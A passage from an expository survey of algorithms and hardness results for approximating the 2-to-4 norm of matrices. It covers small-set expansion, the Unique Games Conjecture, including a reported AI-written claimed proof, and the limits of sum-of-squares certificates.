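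For k = 6, the norm is at most 3³ = 27. All eigenvalues outside the top eigenspace are at most 0.48, so every set of measure δ has expansion at least 0.52(1 − 729√δ). At δ = 2^(−27), this bound is about 0.49, so no set of that size can have expansion much below the example's 0.75. For smaller sets, a higher degree k gives a better bound. With δ = 10⁻²⁰ and k = 19, the guaranteed expansion is about 0.78.

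This graph has been important for the UGC because researchers used it to build systems of equations that they expected to be hard. Barak and colleagues showed that sum-of-squares proofs of constant degree can handle these systems.

### From a spiky function back to a set

The converse is harder, and Barak and colleagues were the first to prove it. Given a spiky function in the top eigenspace, we want to find a small set that expands less than it should. The obvious approach is to take all vertices where the function exceeds some threshold. The proof of Cheeger's inequality, a classical result about expansion, uses this method to find sets of measure up to ½, and requires only that the mean of f·Wf be close to the mean of f².

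This condition is too weak for small sets, as Barak explains in his lecture notes. Take a graph with 10¹⁰ vertices and a function with mean square 1 that satisfies the condition, and add 1,000 to its value at a single vertex. This raises the mean square by only about 0.0001, so the condition still holds, but it raises the mean fourth power by about 100. Such a spike can be added in any graph, so it gives no information about small sets. The proof must therefore use the fact that the function lies entirely in the top eigenspace.

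For the noisy cube and similar graphs, Barak gives a short argument that squares the function f. The eigenfunctions of these graphs are products of signs, and the product of any two is another eigenfunction. If the two have eigenvalues 1 − a and 1 − b, their product has eigenvalue at least 1 − a − b. So if f lies in the top eigenspace, f² lies in the top eigenspace for a slightly lower threshold. If f is spiky, the mean of f⁴ is much larger than the square of the mean of f², and the threshold method then does find a small set.

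In other graphs f² may lie far outside the top eigenspace. Barak and colleagues instead take the function f with the largest 4-norm among those in the space with mean square 1, and suppose that this norm is above 2/√δ. Since the mean square is 1, the vertices where |f| is at least 1/√δ have total measure at most δ. The mean fourth power is more than 16/δ², and the remaining vertices contribute at most 1/δ to it, so almost all of it comes from this small set.

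Let g be the function in the top eigenspace for which Wg = f. Its mean square is at most 1/λ². Because no function in the space is spikier than f, the 4-norm of g is at most 1/λ times that of f. If small sets expand almost perfectly, the neighbours of the vertices where f is large spread over a set many times bigger. Since f averages g over neighbours, g must have values of about the same size on that bigger set, so its mean fourth power must be many times that of f. If the set is bigger by a factor of a large enough constant times 1/λ⁴, this contradicts the bound on g's 4-norm. Most of the full proof deals with vertices where f has different sizes, to avoid counting the same values of g twice.

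For some constant c > 0, if every set of measure at most δ has expansion above 1 − cλ⁸, then the norm is at most 2/√δ. So if the norm is larger, some set of measure at most δ has expansion at most 1 − cλ⁸. For λ = ½, this guarantees only that at least a fraction c/256 of the edges stay inside the set, and most may still leave. The two directions do not match exactly, and the reduction from SSEH needs one more ingredient.

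### What a constant-factor approximation would decide

Raghavendra, Steurer and Prasad Tetali supplied this ingredient. They showed that an algorithm can refute SSEH even if it only recognizes graphs in which small sets expand almost perfectly. For every sufficiently small δ, it has to distinguish two cases:

- Some set of measure at most δ has expansion below 0.1.
- For every δ′ ≥ δ, all sets of measure at most δ′ have expansion above 1 − (δ′)^b, where b is a positive constant.

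We set λ = ½. In the first case, the norm is at least 0.89 · δ^(−1/4), by the calculation above. In the second, we choose a fixed measure δ₀ small enough that 1 − δ₀^b exceeds the expansion the converse requires. The norm is then at most 2/√δ₀. This bound doesn't depend on δ, while the lower bound in the first case grows as δ shrinks.

An algorithm with norm factor γ can tell the cases apart once δ is below a constant times 1/γ⁴. Hopkins and Tiegel state that a γ-approximation therefore distinguishes graphs that have a non-expanding set of measure at most 1/γ⁴ from graphs in which all sets up to some small constant measure expand well. Improving the norm factor from 10 to 5 allows detection of sets 16 times larger, which are harder to detect because their indicators are less spiky.

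For any constant γ, the algorithm solves the graph problem for all sufficiently small δ. Under SSEH that problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm would imply that either P = NP or SSEH is false.

Equivalently, SSEH and P ≠ NP together rule out constant-factor approximation in polynomial time. The earlier reduction from 3-SAT produces a matrix whose size is exponential in about the square root of the number of variables. In this reduction, the matrix has one row per vertex and at most as many columns, and computing the eigenvectors takes polynomial time. However, the hardness result depends on SSEH, which is an unproven assumption about graphs.

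### A better algorithm for graphs than for matrices

Matrices that come from graphs have extra structure that an algorithm can use. The best known polynomial-time algorithm for general matrices, by Hopkins and Tiegel, approximates the norm within a factor of d^(1/8). Applied to a graph, it detects non-expanding sets of measure about d^(−1/2), where d is the dimension of the top eigenspace. Barak, Jonathan Kelner and Steurer had already solved the graph problem for sets of measure d^(−1/3) in 2014. If d is a million, these measures are 0.001 and 0.01. An algorithm for general matrices would need a factor of d^(1/12) to match the 2014 result.

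The spiky function in a graph is close to the indicator of a set. An indicator's entries w are all 0 or 1, so they satisfy w² = w. The spikiest output of a general matrix need not have this extra structure. Barak's lecture notes describe the algorithm for the simplest case, in which the indicator of a set of measure δ lies exactly in the top eigenspace. In the alternative case, every function in the space has a mean fourth power of at most α times the square of its mean square, for some constant α.

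The algorithm first solves a sum-of-squares program of degree 20. If a suitable set exists, the program returns a table of averages that satisfy many of the same rules as averages over a random choice of such a set. We can follow the argument by pretending that the table describes an actual random set S.

Next, the algorithm tests some simple candidates: random functions in the top eigenspace, and the projections of single vertices onto it. If one of them breaks the bound α, the algorithm has found a spiky function. If none does, the projections are all fairly flat, and a calculation with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that two independent draws of S must have a large overlap. In a suitable average, they share at least about

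n · √(δ/(αd))

vertices. The algorithm then picks four vertices and keeps only the draws of S that contain all of them. For a good choice of the four, the ordinary average of the overlap is now at least this large. This step depends on w² = w.

Finally, the algorithm draws a random Gaussian function with the same means and covariances as the indicator of S. Its mean square is δ on average, and its mean fourth power is at least the average overlap divided by n. The function breaks the bound α if the overlap is larger than about αδ²n. Comparing this with the guaranteed overlap gives the condition

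√(δ/(αd)) ≥ constant · αδ²,

which holds if 1/δ is at least a constant times α · d^(1/3). This is the source of the exponent 1/3.

To refute SSEH by this route, the algorithm would have to work for sets of constant measure, independent of d. Barak writes that a factor of polylog n in place of d^(1/3) would also be enough, even if the sum-of-squares program needed polylog n rounds. (The refutation would then assume that NP-hard problems have no quasi-polynomial algorithms.)

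### How much harder the norm could be

Small-set expansion reduces to the norm problem, so approximating the norm within a constant factor is at least as hard as small-set expansion. Barak and colleagues end their paper with three scenarios for how the two problems might compare in difficulty.

| Small-set expansion and Unique Games | Constant-factor approximation of the norm | The UGC |
|---|---|---|
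| Quasi-polynomial time, but no faster | Quasi-polynomial time, but no faster | Essentially false, though a weaker variant holds |
| NP-hard | NP-hard | True |
| Much easier than the norm, perhaps polynomial time | Perhaps NP-hard | False if Unique Games takes polynomial time |

The reduction from 3-SAT in the earlier sections is consistent with all three rows, because it shows only that the norm needs more than polynomial time. Barak and colleagues wrote that even a quasi-polynomial lower bound of this kind for the two graph problems would be a major breakthrough. They took their theorem as some evidence for weak variants of the UGC, because the norm seemed to be a similar problem, but they warned that the norm could be significantly harder.

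The last row would require an algorithm that uses the structure of graphs. Using that structure could help, since matrices from graphs look quite different from those from 3-SAT. The 2014 algorithm is a modest example of this approach, but its guarantee still gets worse as d grows.

Small-set expansion has a subexponential algorithm, so any reduction from 3-SAT that proves it NP-hard must produce very large graphs. Barak's sketch of the algorithm gives a running time of about exp(n^(2ε)) on n-vertex graphs for the version with expansion ε. If a reduction turned formulas with s variables into graphs with s^b vertices, the algorithm would solve 3-SAT in time about exp(s^(2εb)). Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, the proposed replacement for ETH, b must therefore be at least 1/(2ε). For ε = 0.01, a formula with s variables would need a graph with about s⁵⁰ vertices. This size is still polynomial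 in s, so it does not contradict SSEH, but the resulting hardness of the norm would again apply only to enormous matrices.

### The claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

For years the evidence on the UGC was mixed. In 2018, Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed a series of papers, two of them written with Irit Dinur and Guy Kindler, that proved a weaker version. This version states that it is NP-hard to tell whether some assignment satisfies about half of the equations or none satisfies more than a tiny fraction. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) describes this as halfway to the full conjecture. Barak, who had been one of the conjecture's most vocal doubters, called the result very strong evidence for it.

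On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released *The Unique Games Theorem*, a manuscript that claims to prove the full conjecture. It is dated 23 September, comes with a Lean proof, and was one of 722 AI-written manuscripts released together. The newsletter thezvi reports that OpenAI later withdrew three of them, none of which had a Lean proof, so the Unique Games manuscript was not among them.

The next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he was "pretty sure" the proof was correct, but that almost nobody had yet understood any of the proofs in the release. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, has worked on the conjecture for years, partly with Khot. Her first impression was that much of the manuscript was unclear and did not make sense. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone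 result of their own after hearing rumours of an AI proof.

If the proof is correct, Unique Games is NP-hard. The Satisfiability Hypothesis would then rule out quasi-polynomial algorithms for it, which excludes the first row of the table. A polynomial-time algorithm for Unique Games would also prove P = NP. But the proof would not by itself settle SSEH, because the known reduction goes from small-set expansion to Unique Games, so small-set expansion could still be easier.

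A correct proof of the UGC would not by itself settle how hard the norm is to approximate. The reduction to the norm starts from small-set expansion, so the hardness of Unique Games does not carry over. A polynomial-time reduction from Unique Games to small-set expansion, together with a correct proof of the UGC, would prove that approximating the norm within any constant factor is NP-hard. Such a reduction would have to deal with the small sets described earlier, which contain every value of a few variables and so do not correspond to any assignment.

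## The best guarantees known in polynomial time

The best known polynomial-time algorithm approximates the 2-to-4 norm within a factor of d^(1/8), where d is the number of inputs. Hopkins and Tiegel published it in May 2026, and no improvement seems to have appeared since. Earlier algorithms guarantee factors of d^(1/4) and d^(1/6). The assumptions about 3-SAT and small-set expansion rule out constant factors and some slowly growing ones, but not d^ε for any fixed ε > 0.

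### Flattening the coefficients

The simplest bound is the top eigenvalue of the flattened matrix from the first section, which gave 4.56 for the three-unit network, where the true maximum is 4.5. Let the output be an average over the hidden units, so that f(x) is the mean of (aᵢ·x)⁴. Since (aᵢ·x)² is the inner product of aᵢ ⊗ aᵢ and x ⊗ x, the flattened d² × d² matrix is the mean of (aᵢ ⊗ aᵢ)(aᵢ ⊗ aᵢ)ᵀ.

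In higher dimensions the bound can be much worse, because most vectors with d² coordinates do not have the form x ⊗ x. But it never exceeds the true maximum F by more than a factor of d. To see this, arrange the top eigenvector as a d × d matrix B. The squares of its entries add up to 1, and the eigenvalue is the mean of (aᵢᵀBaᵢ)². We can take B to be symmetric, since only its symmetric part affects aᵢᵀBaᵢ. It then has perpendicular unit eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d whose squares add up to 1, and

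aᵢᵀBaᵢ = λ₁(aᵢ·v₁)² + … + λ_d(aᵢ·v_d)².

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of this sum is at most (aᵢ·v₁)⁴ + … + (aᵢ·v_d)⁴. Averaging over the units gives f(v₁) + … + f(v_d), which is at most dF. Flattening therefore has an output factor of d and a norm factor of d^(1/4). At least one of the vectors v₁, …, v_d has an output of at least 1/d times the bound, so flattening also finds a good input.

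Hopkins and Tiegel show that this analysis is tight up to a constant, using rows with independent standard normal entries. With very many rows, the values aᵢ·x for any unit input x look like draws from a standard normal distribution, so f(x) is close to 3. For the flattened bound, B can be the identity matrix divided by √d. Then aᵢᵀBaᵢ is the squared length of aᵢ divided by √d, and the mean of its square is d + 2. When d = 1,000, flattening gives 1,002 instead of 3 and overestimates the norm by a factor of about 4.3.

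A sum-of-squares program would avoid this particular loss. The quartic here is essentially 3(x₁² + … + x_d²)², so it is also represented by three times the identity matrix, with top eigenvalue 3. Flattening is faster because it skips the search for a better matrix.

### Testing the rows as inputs

Another approach computes the output for a short list of well-chosen inputs and proves that the maximum cannot be much larger than the largest value found. Guth, Maldague and Urschel (2023) use this approach in *Estimating the Matrix p→q Norm* to improve on a bound that Daureen Steinberg analysed in 2005.

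Steinberg's bound depends only on the length R of the longest row and the spectral norm σ. It is easiest to state for sums, and the approximation factor is the same for averages. For a unit input, each hidden value is at most R in absolute value, and their squares sum to at most σ². The sum of their fourth powers is therefore at most R²σ².

The upper bound R²σ² is at most √n times the maximum F. The unit vector along the longest row has inner product R with that row, so F is at least R⁴. At the top singular vector, the unit input that attains the spectral norm σ, the squares of the n inner products add up to σ², so their fourth powers add up to at least σ⁴/n. F is therefore at least the geometric mean of R⁴ and σ⁴/n, which is R²σ²/√n. The 2-to-4 norm is the fourth root of F, so its approximation factor is n^(1/8).

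Guth and colleagues test every row of A, rescaled to length 1, along with the top singular vector. Let τ be the largest 4-norm these inputs produce, ν the true norm of A, and w a unit input that attains ν. The proof fixes a threshold λ and considers two cases.

- If no hidden value aᵢ·w exceeds λR in size, then Steinberg's argument gives the stronger bound ν⁴ ≤ λ²R²σ². The test inputs ensure that R ≤ τ and σ² ≤ √n · τ², so ν⁴ ≤ λ²√n · τ⁴.
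- If some row a has a value |a·w| above λR, then w points partly along that row. The component of w along a has length c > λ, and the rest has length √(1 − c²), which is at most 1 − c²/2. By the triangle inequality, ν ≤ cτ + (1 − c²/2)ν, and so τ ≥ cν/2 > λν/2.

Setting λ = 2^(2/3) · n^(−1/12) makes the two guarantees equal, and in both cases ν is at most 1.26 · n^(1/12) · τ. The factor 1.26 · n^(1/12) is 3.99 for a million rows and 7.09 for a billion.

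The bound is often better on real data. Guth and colleagues tested the method on the adjacency matrices of 13 graphs from a public collection, with up to 540,486 vertices, and found inputs provably within a factor of 1.33 to 2.60 of the best. They also tested a normalized version of each matrix. Across all these tests, trying the rows gave a better input than Steinberg's two in only about 30% of cases, and by at most 6.8%, but it improved the guarantee in more than 80%.

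In the worst case, the exponent 1/12 is the best that this list of inputs can give. Guth and colleagues construct an example with n = 10¹² rows of length 1. Every row has an entry of 0.001 in the first coordinate, the first 10⁸ rows also have an entry of 0.1 in the second, and the rest of each row's length lies in a coordinate that no other row uses. The second coordinate vector produces an output of 10⁸ × 0.1⁴ = 10,000, while the first produces 1 and each row produces at most about 2. The first two coordinate vectors produce the same sum of squares, a million, so both nearly attain the spectral norm. An algorithm that tries the first but not the second finds no output above about 2 and misses the true norm by a factor of more than 8. Another matrix has nearly the same measurements but a largest output below a small constant, so no algorithm can distinguish the two matrices from these measurements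 alone.

### Reducing the number of rows

The factor n^(1/12) grows with the number of hidden units, which can be far larger than the number of inputs. Hopkins and Tiegel remove this dependence with a trick they credit to reviewers of their paper. The quartic is a sum of squares of inner products between aᵢ ⊗ aᵢ and x ⊗ x, in a space of d² dimensions. Joshua Batson, Daniel Spielman and Nikhil Srivastava showed that in D dimensions, a rescaled selection of about D such squares approximates the whole sum within a constant factor. So about d² rescaled rows are enough to preserve the output for every input to within a constant factor.

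Once n is reduced to about d², the method of Guth and colleagues approximates the norm within a factor of d^(1/6), up to a constant. Steinberg's bound becomes d^(1/4), which is no better than the bound from flattening.

The reduction is necessary. Hopkins and Tiegel describe a matrix with about d³ rows, in which one row in d has ±√d in the first coordinate and the others have 0 there. The mean square along this direction is (1/d) × d = 1, about the same as in most other directions, but the mean fourth power is (1/d) × d² = d. To hide this direction from the test inputs, the rows with large entries also have random entries in the other coordinates, which increase their length to about d^(3/4). These rows are then nearly perpendicular to the first coordinate vector, and every test input has an output below a constant, so the algorithm is off by a factor of d^(1/4).

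When the input is one of these long rows, that row's unit has a value of d^(3/4), whose fourth power is d³. This adds only about 1 to an average over d³ units but adds d to an average over d² units, so the test is more sensitive with fewer rows.

### A quartic as a family of matrices

Hopkins and Tiegel use a longer list of test inputs and a different argument for why it is sufficient. They start with a d × d matrix for each unit vector v,

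M_v = the mean of (aᵢ·v)² aᵢaᵢᵀ.

M_v is the matrix of a single squaring layer in which each unit has an extra weight of (aᵢ·v)², so units that respond strongly to v count for more. For any unit vector u, uᵀM_vu is the mean of (aᵢ·v)²(aᵢ·u)². This equals f(v) when u = v, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality it is always at most √(f(u)f(v)), which is at most F. The largest eigenvalue of M_v, maximized over all unit vectors v, is therefore F.

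So far this only restates the problem, since we still have to maximize over v, and the top eigenvalue of M_v has no simple formula in terms of v. The Frobenius norm of M_v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, does have one:

‖M_v‖²_F = the mean of (aᵢ·v)²(aⱼ·v)²(aᵢ·aⱼ)² over all pairs i, j.

It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Since there are d eigenvalues, all nonnegative, it lies between the largest eigenvalue and √d times the largest. Replacing one norm with the other therefore changes the output by at most a factor of √d, which is a factor of d^(1/8) in the 2-to-4 norm.

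The Frobenius norm is still hard to maximize directly, because its square is another quartic in v. But this quartic has a good upper bound that eigenvalue computations can find. For a fixed i, averaging over j gives vᵀMᵢv, where

Mᵢ = the mean of (aᵢ·aⱼ)² aⱼaⱼᵀ over all j.

Let μᵢ be the largest eigenvalue of Mᵢ. Then vᵀMᵢv is at most μᵢ, so ‖M_v‖²_F is at most the mean of μᵢ(aᵢ·v)². This is a quadratic form in v, and its matrix is

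M̃ = the mean of μᵢ aᵢaᵢᵀ.

If μ̃ is the largest eigenvalue of M̃, then F² ≤ μ̃. The argument in effect uses eigenvalues twice, once to eliminate each of the two copies of v.

### Why the bound is within √d

It remains to show that μ̃ cannot be much larger than F². The list of test inputs contains the d coordinate vectors, the n rows rescaled to length 1, the top eigenvector uᵢ of each Mᵢ, and the top eigenvector ũ of M̃. Let K be the largest output on these inputs. Applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality three times gives μ̃ ≤ dK².

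The first bounds μᵢ, the mean of (aᵢ·aⱼ)²(aⱼ·uᵢ)² over j. This is at most the square root of the mean of (aᵢ·aⱼ)⁴ times the square root of f(uᵢ). The mean of (aᵢ·aⱼ)⁴ is f(aᵢ). Since the rescaled row is on the list, f(aᵢ) is at most K|aᵢ|⁴, where |aᵢ| is the length of the row. Therefore μᵢ ≤ K|aᵢ|².

Next, μ̃ is the mean of μᵢ(aᵢ·ũ)², so it is at most K times the mean of |aᵢ|²(aᵢ·ũ)². That mean is at most the square root of the mean of |aᵢ|⁴, times √f(ũ), which is at most √K.

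The last step shows that the rows cannot be too long on average. Expanding |aᵢ|⁴ gives a sum over all d² pairs of coordinates, and each term is the product of the squares of two entries of aᵢ. The mean of such a product is at most √(f(e_r)f(e_s)), where e_r and e_s are the two coordinate vectors. These are on the list too, so the mean of |aᵢ|⁴ is at most d²K. Combining the three bounds gives

μ̃ ≤ K · √(d²K) · √K = dK².

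Therefore F ≤ √μ̃ ≤ √d · K ≤ √d · F. For every matrix, both √μ̃ and √d · K are upper bounds on the output and are at most √d times the true maximum. The best input on the list has an output of at least F/√d. This solves the decision, search and upper-bound versions of the problem to within a factor of √d in the output, or d^(1/8) in the norm.

The whole algorithm is as follows.

1. For each row aᵢ, compute the matrix Mᵢ, its largest eigenvalue μᵢ and the corresponding eigenvector uᵢ.
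2. Form M̃ from the values μᵢ, and compute its largest eigenvalue μ̃ and the eigenvector ũ.
3. Compute the output for the d coordinate vectors, the n rescaled rows, the n vectors uᵢ, and ũ.
4. Return the input with the largest output as a lower bound on F, and √μ̃ as an upper bound.

Step 1 takes the most time. Each Mᵢ takes about nd² operations to build and d³ to analyse, so the total is O(n²d² + nd³). With 1,000 inputs and a million rows, n²d² is 10¹⁸. Hopkins and Tiegel note that the algorithm is still much faster than solving the semidefinite program for a sum-of-squares certificate. They also prove that such a certificate exists with the same guarantee, which matters for the statistical applications.

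### Two examples

For the three-unit network with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), we can run the algorithm by hand, using sums instead of means. The row (1, 0) has inner products 1, 0 and 1 with the three rows, so M₁ is the sum of the first and third outer products:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| M₁ | 2 | 1 |
| | 1 | 1 |

Its largest eigenvalue is (3 + √5)/2, or about 2.618, and by symmetry μ₂ is the same. For the row (1, 1), the squared inner products are 1, 1 and 4, and the largest eigenvalue of M₃ is 9. The matrix M̃ is then 2.618 times the identity plus 9 times the all-ones matrix, so its largest eigenvalue is 2.618 + 18 = 20.618. The upper bound is √20.618, about 4.54, slightly better than the 4.56 from flattening. The third row, rescaled to length 1, is the best input, so the lower bound is exactly 4.5.

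When there are many Gaussian rows, μᵢ is close to 3|aᵢ|² and M̃ is close to 3(d + 2) times the identity, so the upper bound is about √(3(d + 2)). With 1,000 inputs, this bound is about 55, while flattening gives 1,002 and the true value is 3. The algorithm therefore overestimates the true value by a factor of √((d + 2)/3), which is the square root of flattening's factor.

### Why this method stops at d^(1/8)

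The Gaussian example also shows why the Frobenius norm cannot give a better factor. For a unit vector v, M_v is close to I + 2vvᵀ, which has one eigenvalue of 3 and d − 1 eigenvalues of 1. The Frobenius norm of this matrix is √(d + 8), but its largest eigenvalue is 3. Even an algorithm that maximized the Frobenius norm exactly would overestimate the output by a factor of about √d/3.

Hopkins and Tiegel suggest using the Schatten p-norm of M_v, which gives less weight to the many small eigenvalues. It is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the eigenvalues. For p = 2 it is the Frobenius norm, and as p grows it approaches the largest eigenvalue. It is within a factor of d^(1/p) of the largest eigenvalue, so certifying this bound for all v would give a norm factor of d^(1/(4p)).

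With p = 3 the factor would be d^(1/12), enough to match the best known algorithm for small-set expansion, and with p = 4 it would be d^(1/16). If p grew like log d, the factor would be a constant, which the reduction from 3-SAT rules out in polynomial time under its assumption. Under that assumption, any method for certifying these norms must therefore take more than polynomial time when p is that large, but a polynomial-time method could still exist for each fixed p.

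So far nobody has found one for p = 4. Hopkins and Tiegel write that their analysis does not seem to extend beyond p = 2. The formulas suggest one reason. For p = 2, each pair of rows has the weight (aᵢ·aⱼ)², which cannot be negative, so replacing vᵀMᵢv by its largest possible value can only increase the total. For p = 4, the sum runs over four rows at a time, with weights

(aᵢ·aⱼ)(aⱼ·aₖ)(aₖ·aₗ)(aₗ·aᵢ).

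Some of these weights may be negative, and much of the sum may cancel. Bounding each term separately would lose the cancellation.

Negative output weights cause a similar difficulty. If the network may subtract some of its fourth powers, the weights in the formula for ‖M_v‖²_F no longer all have the same sign, so the proof does not cover general quartics. It also does not carry over to the problem of maximizing over product vectors from the 3-SAT reduction. The proof relies on exchanging all four copies of the same vector, but the form in that problem takes two different vectors.

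For even powers q above 4, the algorithm uses (aᵢ·aⱼ)^(q−2) instead of (aᵢ·aⱼ)² and approximates the 2-to-q norm within a factor of d^(1/4 − 1/(2q)). This factor is d^(1/6) for q = 6 and approaches d^(1/4) as q grows.

### How much room is left

The following table compares the three methods for a network with 4,096 inputs. The middle row leaves out constants. The last column shows how small the true maximum could be if a method gave an upper bound of 10,000 on the output.

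| Method | Norm factor | At d = 4,096 | Output factor | Smallest possible maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattening | d^(1/4) | 8 | 4,096 | 2.4 |
| Guth and colleagues, with fewer rows | d^(1/6) | 4 | 256 | 39 |
| Hopkins and Tiegel | d^(1/8) | 2.83 | 64 | 156 |

With a million inputs, the algorithm of Hopkins and Tiegel has a norm factor of 5.6 and an output factor of 1,000.

The reduction from 3-SAT excludes norm factors up to about 2^√(log d) for square matrices. For d = 4,096, this is about 11, while the algorithm guarantees 2.83. The two results are consistent because the hardness theorem is asymptotic. With logarithms to base 2, d^(1/8) does not overtake 2^√(log d) until d reaches 2⁶⁴. Guth and colleagues similarly note that their own algorithm's factor for a million rows is smaller than ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8, even though the same assumption rules out a factor of log n for large n.

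Hopkins and Tiegel ask whether, for every ε > 0, some polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor of d^ε. The reduction from 3-SAT does not rule this out. They say a positive answer would be a major breakthrough, because it would give similarly strong algorithms for small-set expansion. Sum-of-squares methods would need a higher degree as ε shrinks, but they could still run in polynomial time for any fixed ε.

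### General quartics

The best guarantees are weaker when the output layer can have negative weights. Hou and So approximate the largest absolute value of a general quartic within an output factor proportional to d/log d, by choosing some of the arguments at random. They first replace the quartic with a form T(u, v, w, z) that has four separate arguments, which changes the maximum by at most a constant factor. When v, w and z are fixed at their best values, T is the inner product of u with a fixed vector. A random unit vector u then achieves at least a constant times √(log d/d) of the best value with probability at least 1/poly(d).

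The algorithm draws u and v in this way. This leaves a form in w and z whose maximum is a spectral norm, which is easy to compute. The two random choices together lose a factor proportional to d/log d. If the procedure is repeated polynomially many times, at least one attempt very likely succeeds. The same factor holds when the inputs come from an L_p ball with p above 2, although the algorithm must then approximate the maximum over w and z.

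For 4,096 inputs, the guarantee of d/log d for arbitrary quartics is about 490, ignoring constant factors, compared with 64 for sums of fourth powers. Much of this difference comes from Hopkins and Tiegel's algorithm. In 2016, Bhattiprolu and colleagues observed that the best known multiplicative guarantee for the 2-to-4 norm was the one for arbitrary quartics, which does not use the fact that the polynomial is a sum of fourth powers.

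One algorithm achieves an approximation factor of O(d/k) in time d^O(k), where k can be any multiple of 8 up to d. The analysis raises the quartic to the power k/4, which gives a polynomial of degree k, and looks for a matrix with a small top eigenvalue that represents this polynomial. A higher degree gives more freedom in choosing the matrix. For example, the coefficient of a product of four different variables can be distributed over 24 entries, and that of a product of k different variables over k! entries. Distributing the coefficients evenly keeps the eigenvalues small.

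Terms such as x₁ᵏ cause difficulty because each occupies a single entry, so Bhattiprolu and colleagues reduce the problem to polynomials in which no variable appears twice in the same term. Standard reductions multiply the number of variables by k, which would cancel the benefit of the higher degree, but theirs only doubles it. To improve the factor from d² to d, they also group terms into products of a quadratic and a simpler polynomial, since quadratics are easy to maximize. The resulting algorithm computes top eigenvectors of d^O(k) matrices of size d × d and does not solve a semidefinite program.

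If the quartic has no negative coefficients, the output factor improves to O(√(d/k)). For constant k, this is the same √d that Hopkins and Tiegel obtain for sums of fourth powers. For a quartic with m terms, the factor is O(√(m/k)).

### Algorithms that take more than polynomial time

Setting k = d^α in this algorithm trades running time against accuracy for the 2-to-4 norm. The algorithm runs in time about exp(d^α), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, and approximates the norm within a factor of d^((1−α)/4). This factor is d^(1/4) for α = 0, the same as flattening, and a constant for α = 1, which exhaustive search also achieves in time exponential in d. With this algorithm, a factor of d^(1/8) requires α = ½ and time about exp(√d), whereas Hopkins and Tiegel achieve the same factor in polynomial time. A factor of d^(1/16) requires α = ¾ and time about exp(d^(3/4)) with this algorithm.

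In 2012, Barak and colleagues gave an algorithm that distinguishes norms below a constant c from norms above a larger constant C in time about exp(√n), where n is the number of rows, under a promise that compares the hidden values with their own mean square. The algorithm is simple when every unit input gives a mean square of exactly 1. Then the mean squared length of the rows is d, so some row has length at least √d. The unit input along this row gives the row's hidden unit a value of at least √d, so the mean fourth power is at least d²/n even if all other hidden units are zero.

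If d²/n is greater than C⁴, the norm is greater than C, and the algorithm can output "large" without further computation. Otherwise d is at most C²√n, and exhaustive search over the inputs takes time exponential in √n. For a matrix with 10⁸ rows and C = 2, the search is needed only when d is at most 40,000.

The bound exp(√n) is subexponential in the number of rows n, but not always in the number of inputs d. When n is about d², it is no better than searching the whole sphere in d dimensions. The result is more useful for small-set expansion, where n is the number of vertices of the graph and the result roughly matches the earlier subexponential algorithm of Sanjeev Arora, Barak and Steurer. For general even q, the running time is about exp(n^(2/q)), so this version of the problem gets easier in terms of n as q grows.

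### Approximation with an additive error

Some algorithms approximate the maximum to within an additive error instead of a multiplicative factor. Barak and colleagues showed that sum-of-squares programs with O(log n/ε²) rounds compute F, the maximum of the sum of fourth powers, with an error of at most ε · R²σ². Here R is again the length of the longest row and σ is the spectral norm. The running time is quasi-polynomial for fixed ε. Their proof uses results about quantum entanglement, including a limit on how strongly one system can be entangled with many others.

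Brandão and Harrow (2015), in *Estimating operator norms using covering nets*, obtained comparable and in some cases better guarantees by enumerating a list of candidate points. They used lists much smaller than those needed to cover the whole sphere. Such lists exist in spaces where a vector's size is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. According to Hopkins and Tiegel, the running time is n^O(1/ε²), which is polynomial for any fixed ε.

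The error is small compared with F when F is close to Steinberg's bound R²σ². In the three-unit network, R² is 2 and σ² is 3, so the bound is 6, while the maximum is 4.5. An algorithm with ε = 0.1 would find the maximum to within 0.6. For the matrix that multiplies each input by √d, both R² and σ² are d, and F is exactly their product. When a single unit can dominate the output like this, the additive guarantee is as good as a multiplicative one.

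This guarantee gives little information about matrices whose output is always spread over many units. With Gaussian rows and n = d², R² is about d, while σ² and F are both about d², up to constants. The error term is then about ε · d³, which exceeds F unless ε is below a constant times 1/d. At that precision, the running time n^O(1/ε²) becomes n^O(d²), which is worse than exhaustive search. Barak and colleagues note the same problem for matrices from graphs. There the mean squared row length equals the dimension of the top eigenspace, so the error term grows with that dimension even when the norm stays constant.

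## What sum-of-squares certificates cannot do

Raising the degree can only improve a sum-of-squares bound, but no fixed degree is enough to approximate the 2-to-4 norm within any constant factor. Harrow, Natarajan and Wu (2016), in *Limitations of semidefinite programs for separable states and entangled games*, proved that the degree must be at least log d, up to factors of log log d. This was the first proof that the degree must grow with d at all. At that degree, searching for a certificate takes quasi-polynomial time. The proof assumes no conjecture, but it applies only to sum-of-squares methods.

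### Averages that no distribution has

As in the first section, a semidefinite program finds the smallest c for which c − f is a sum of squares plus a multiple of x₁² + … + x_d² − 1, all of degree at most k. It has a dual program with the same optimal value, which searches for a pseudo-expectation Ẽ. This is a linear rule that assigns a number Ẽ[p] to every polynomial p of degree at most k, under three conditions:

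- Ẽ[1] = 1.
- Ẽ[p²] ≥ 0 for every polynomial p of degree at most k/2.
- Ẽ[(x₁² + … + x_d² − 1)·q] = 0 for every polynomial q of degree at most k − 2.

Averages over any probability distribution on the sphere meet these conditions. Other rules also meet them, because the conditions only concern polynomials of low degree.

Suppose that some pseudo-expectation Ẽ of degree k has Ẽ[f] = 10. Then no certificate of degree k can prove that f is at most 9. Such a certificate would write 9 − f as a sum of squares on the sphere, and applying Ẽ to both sides would give 9 − 10 = −1 on the left and a nonnegative number on the right. So if the maximum of f is 1, every upper bound proved by a certificate of degree k is at least ten times too high.

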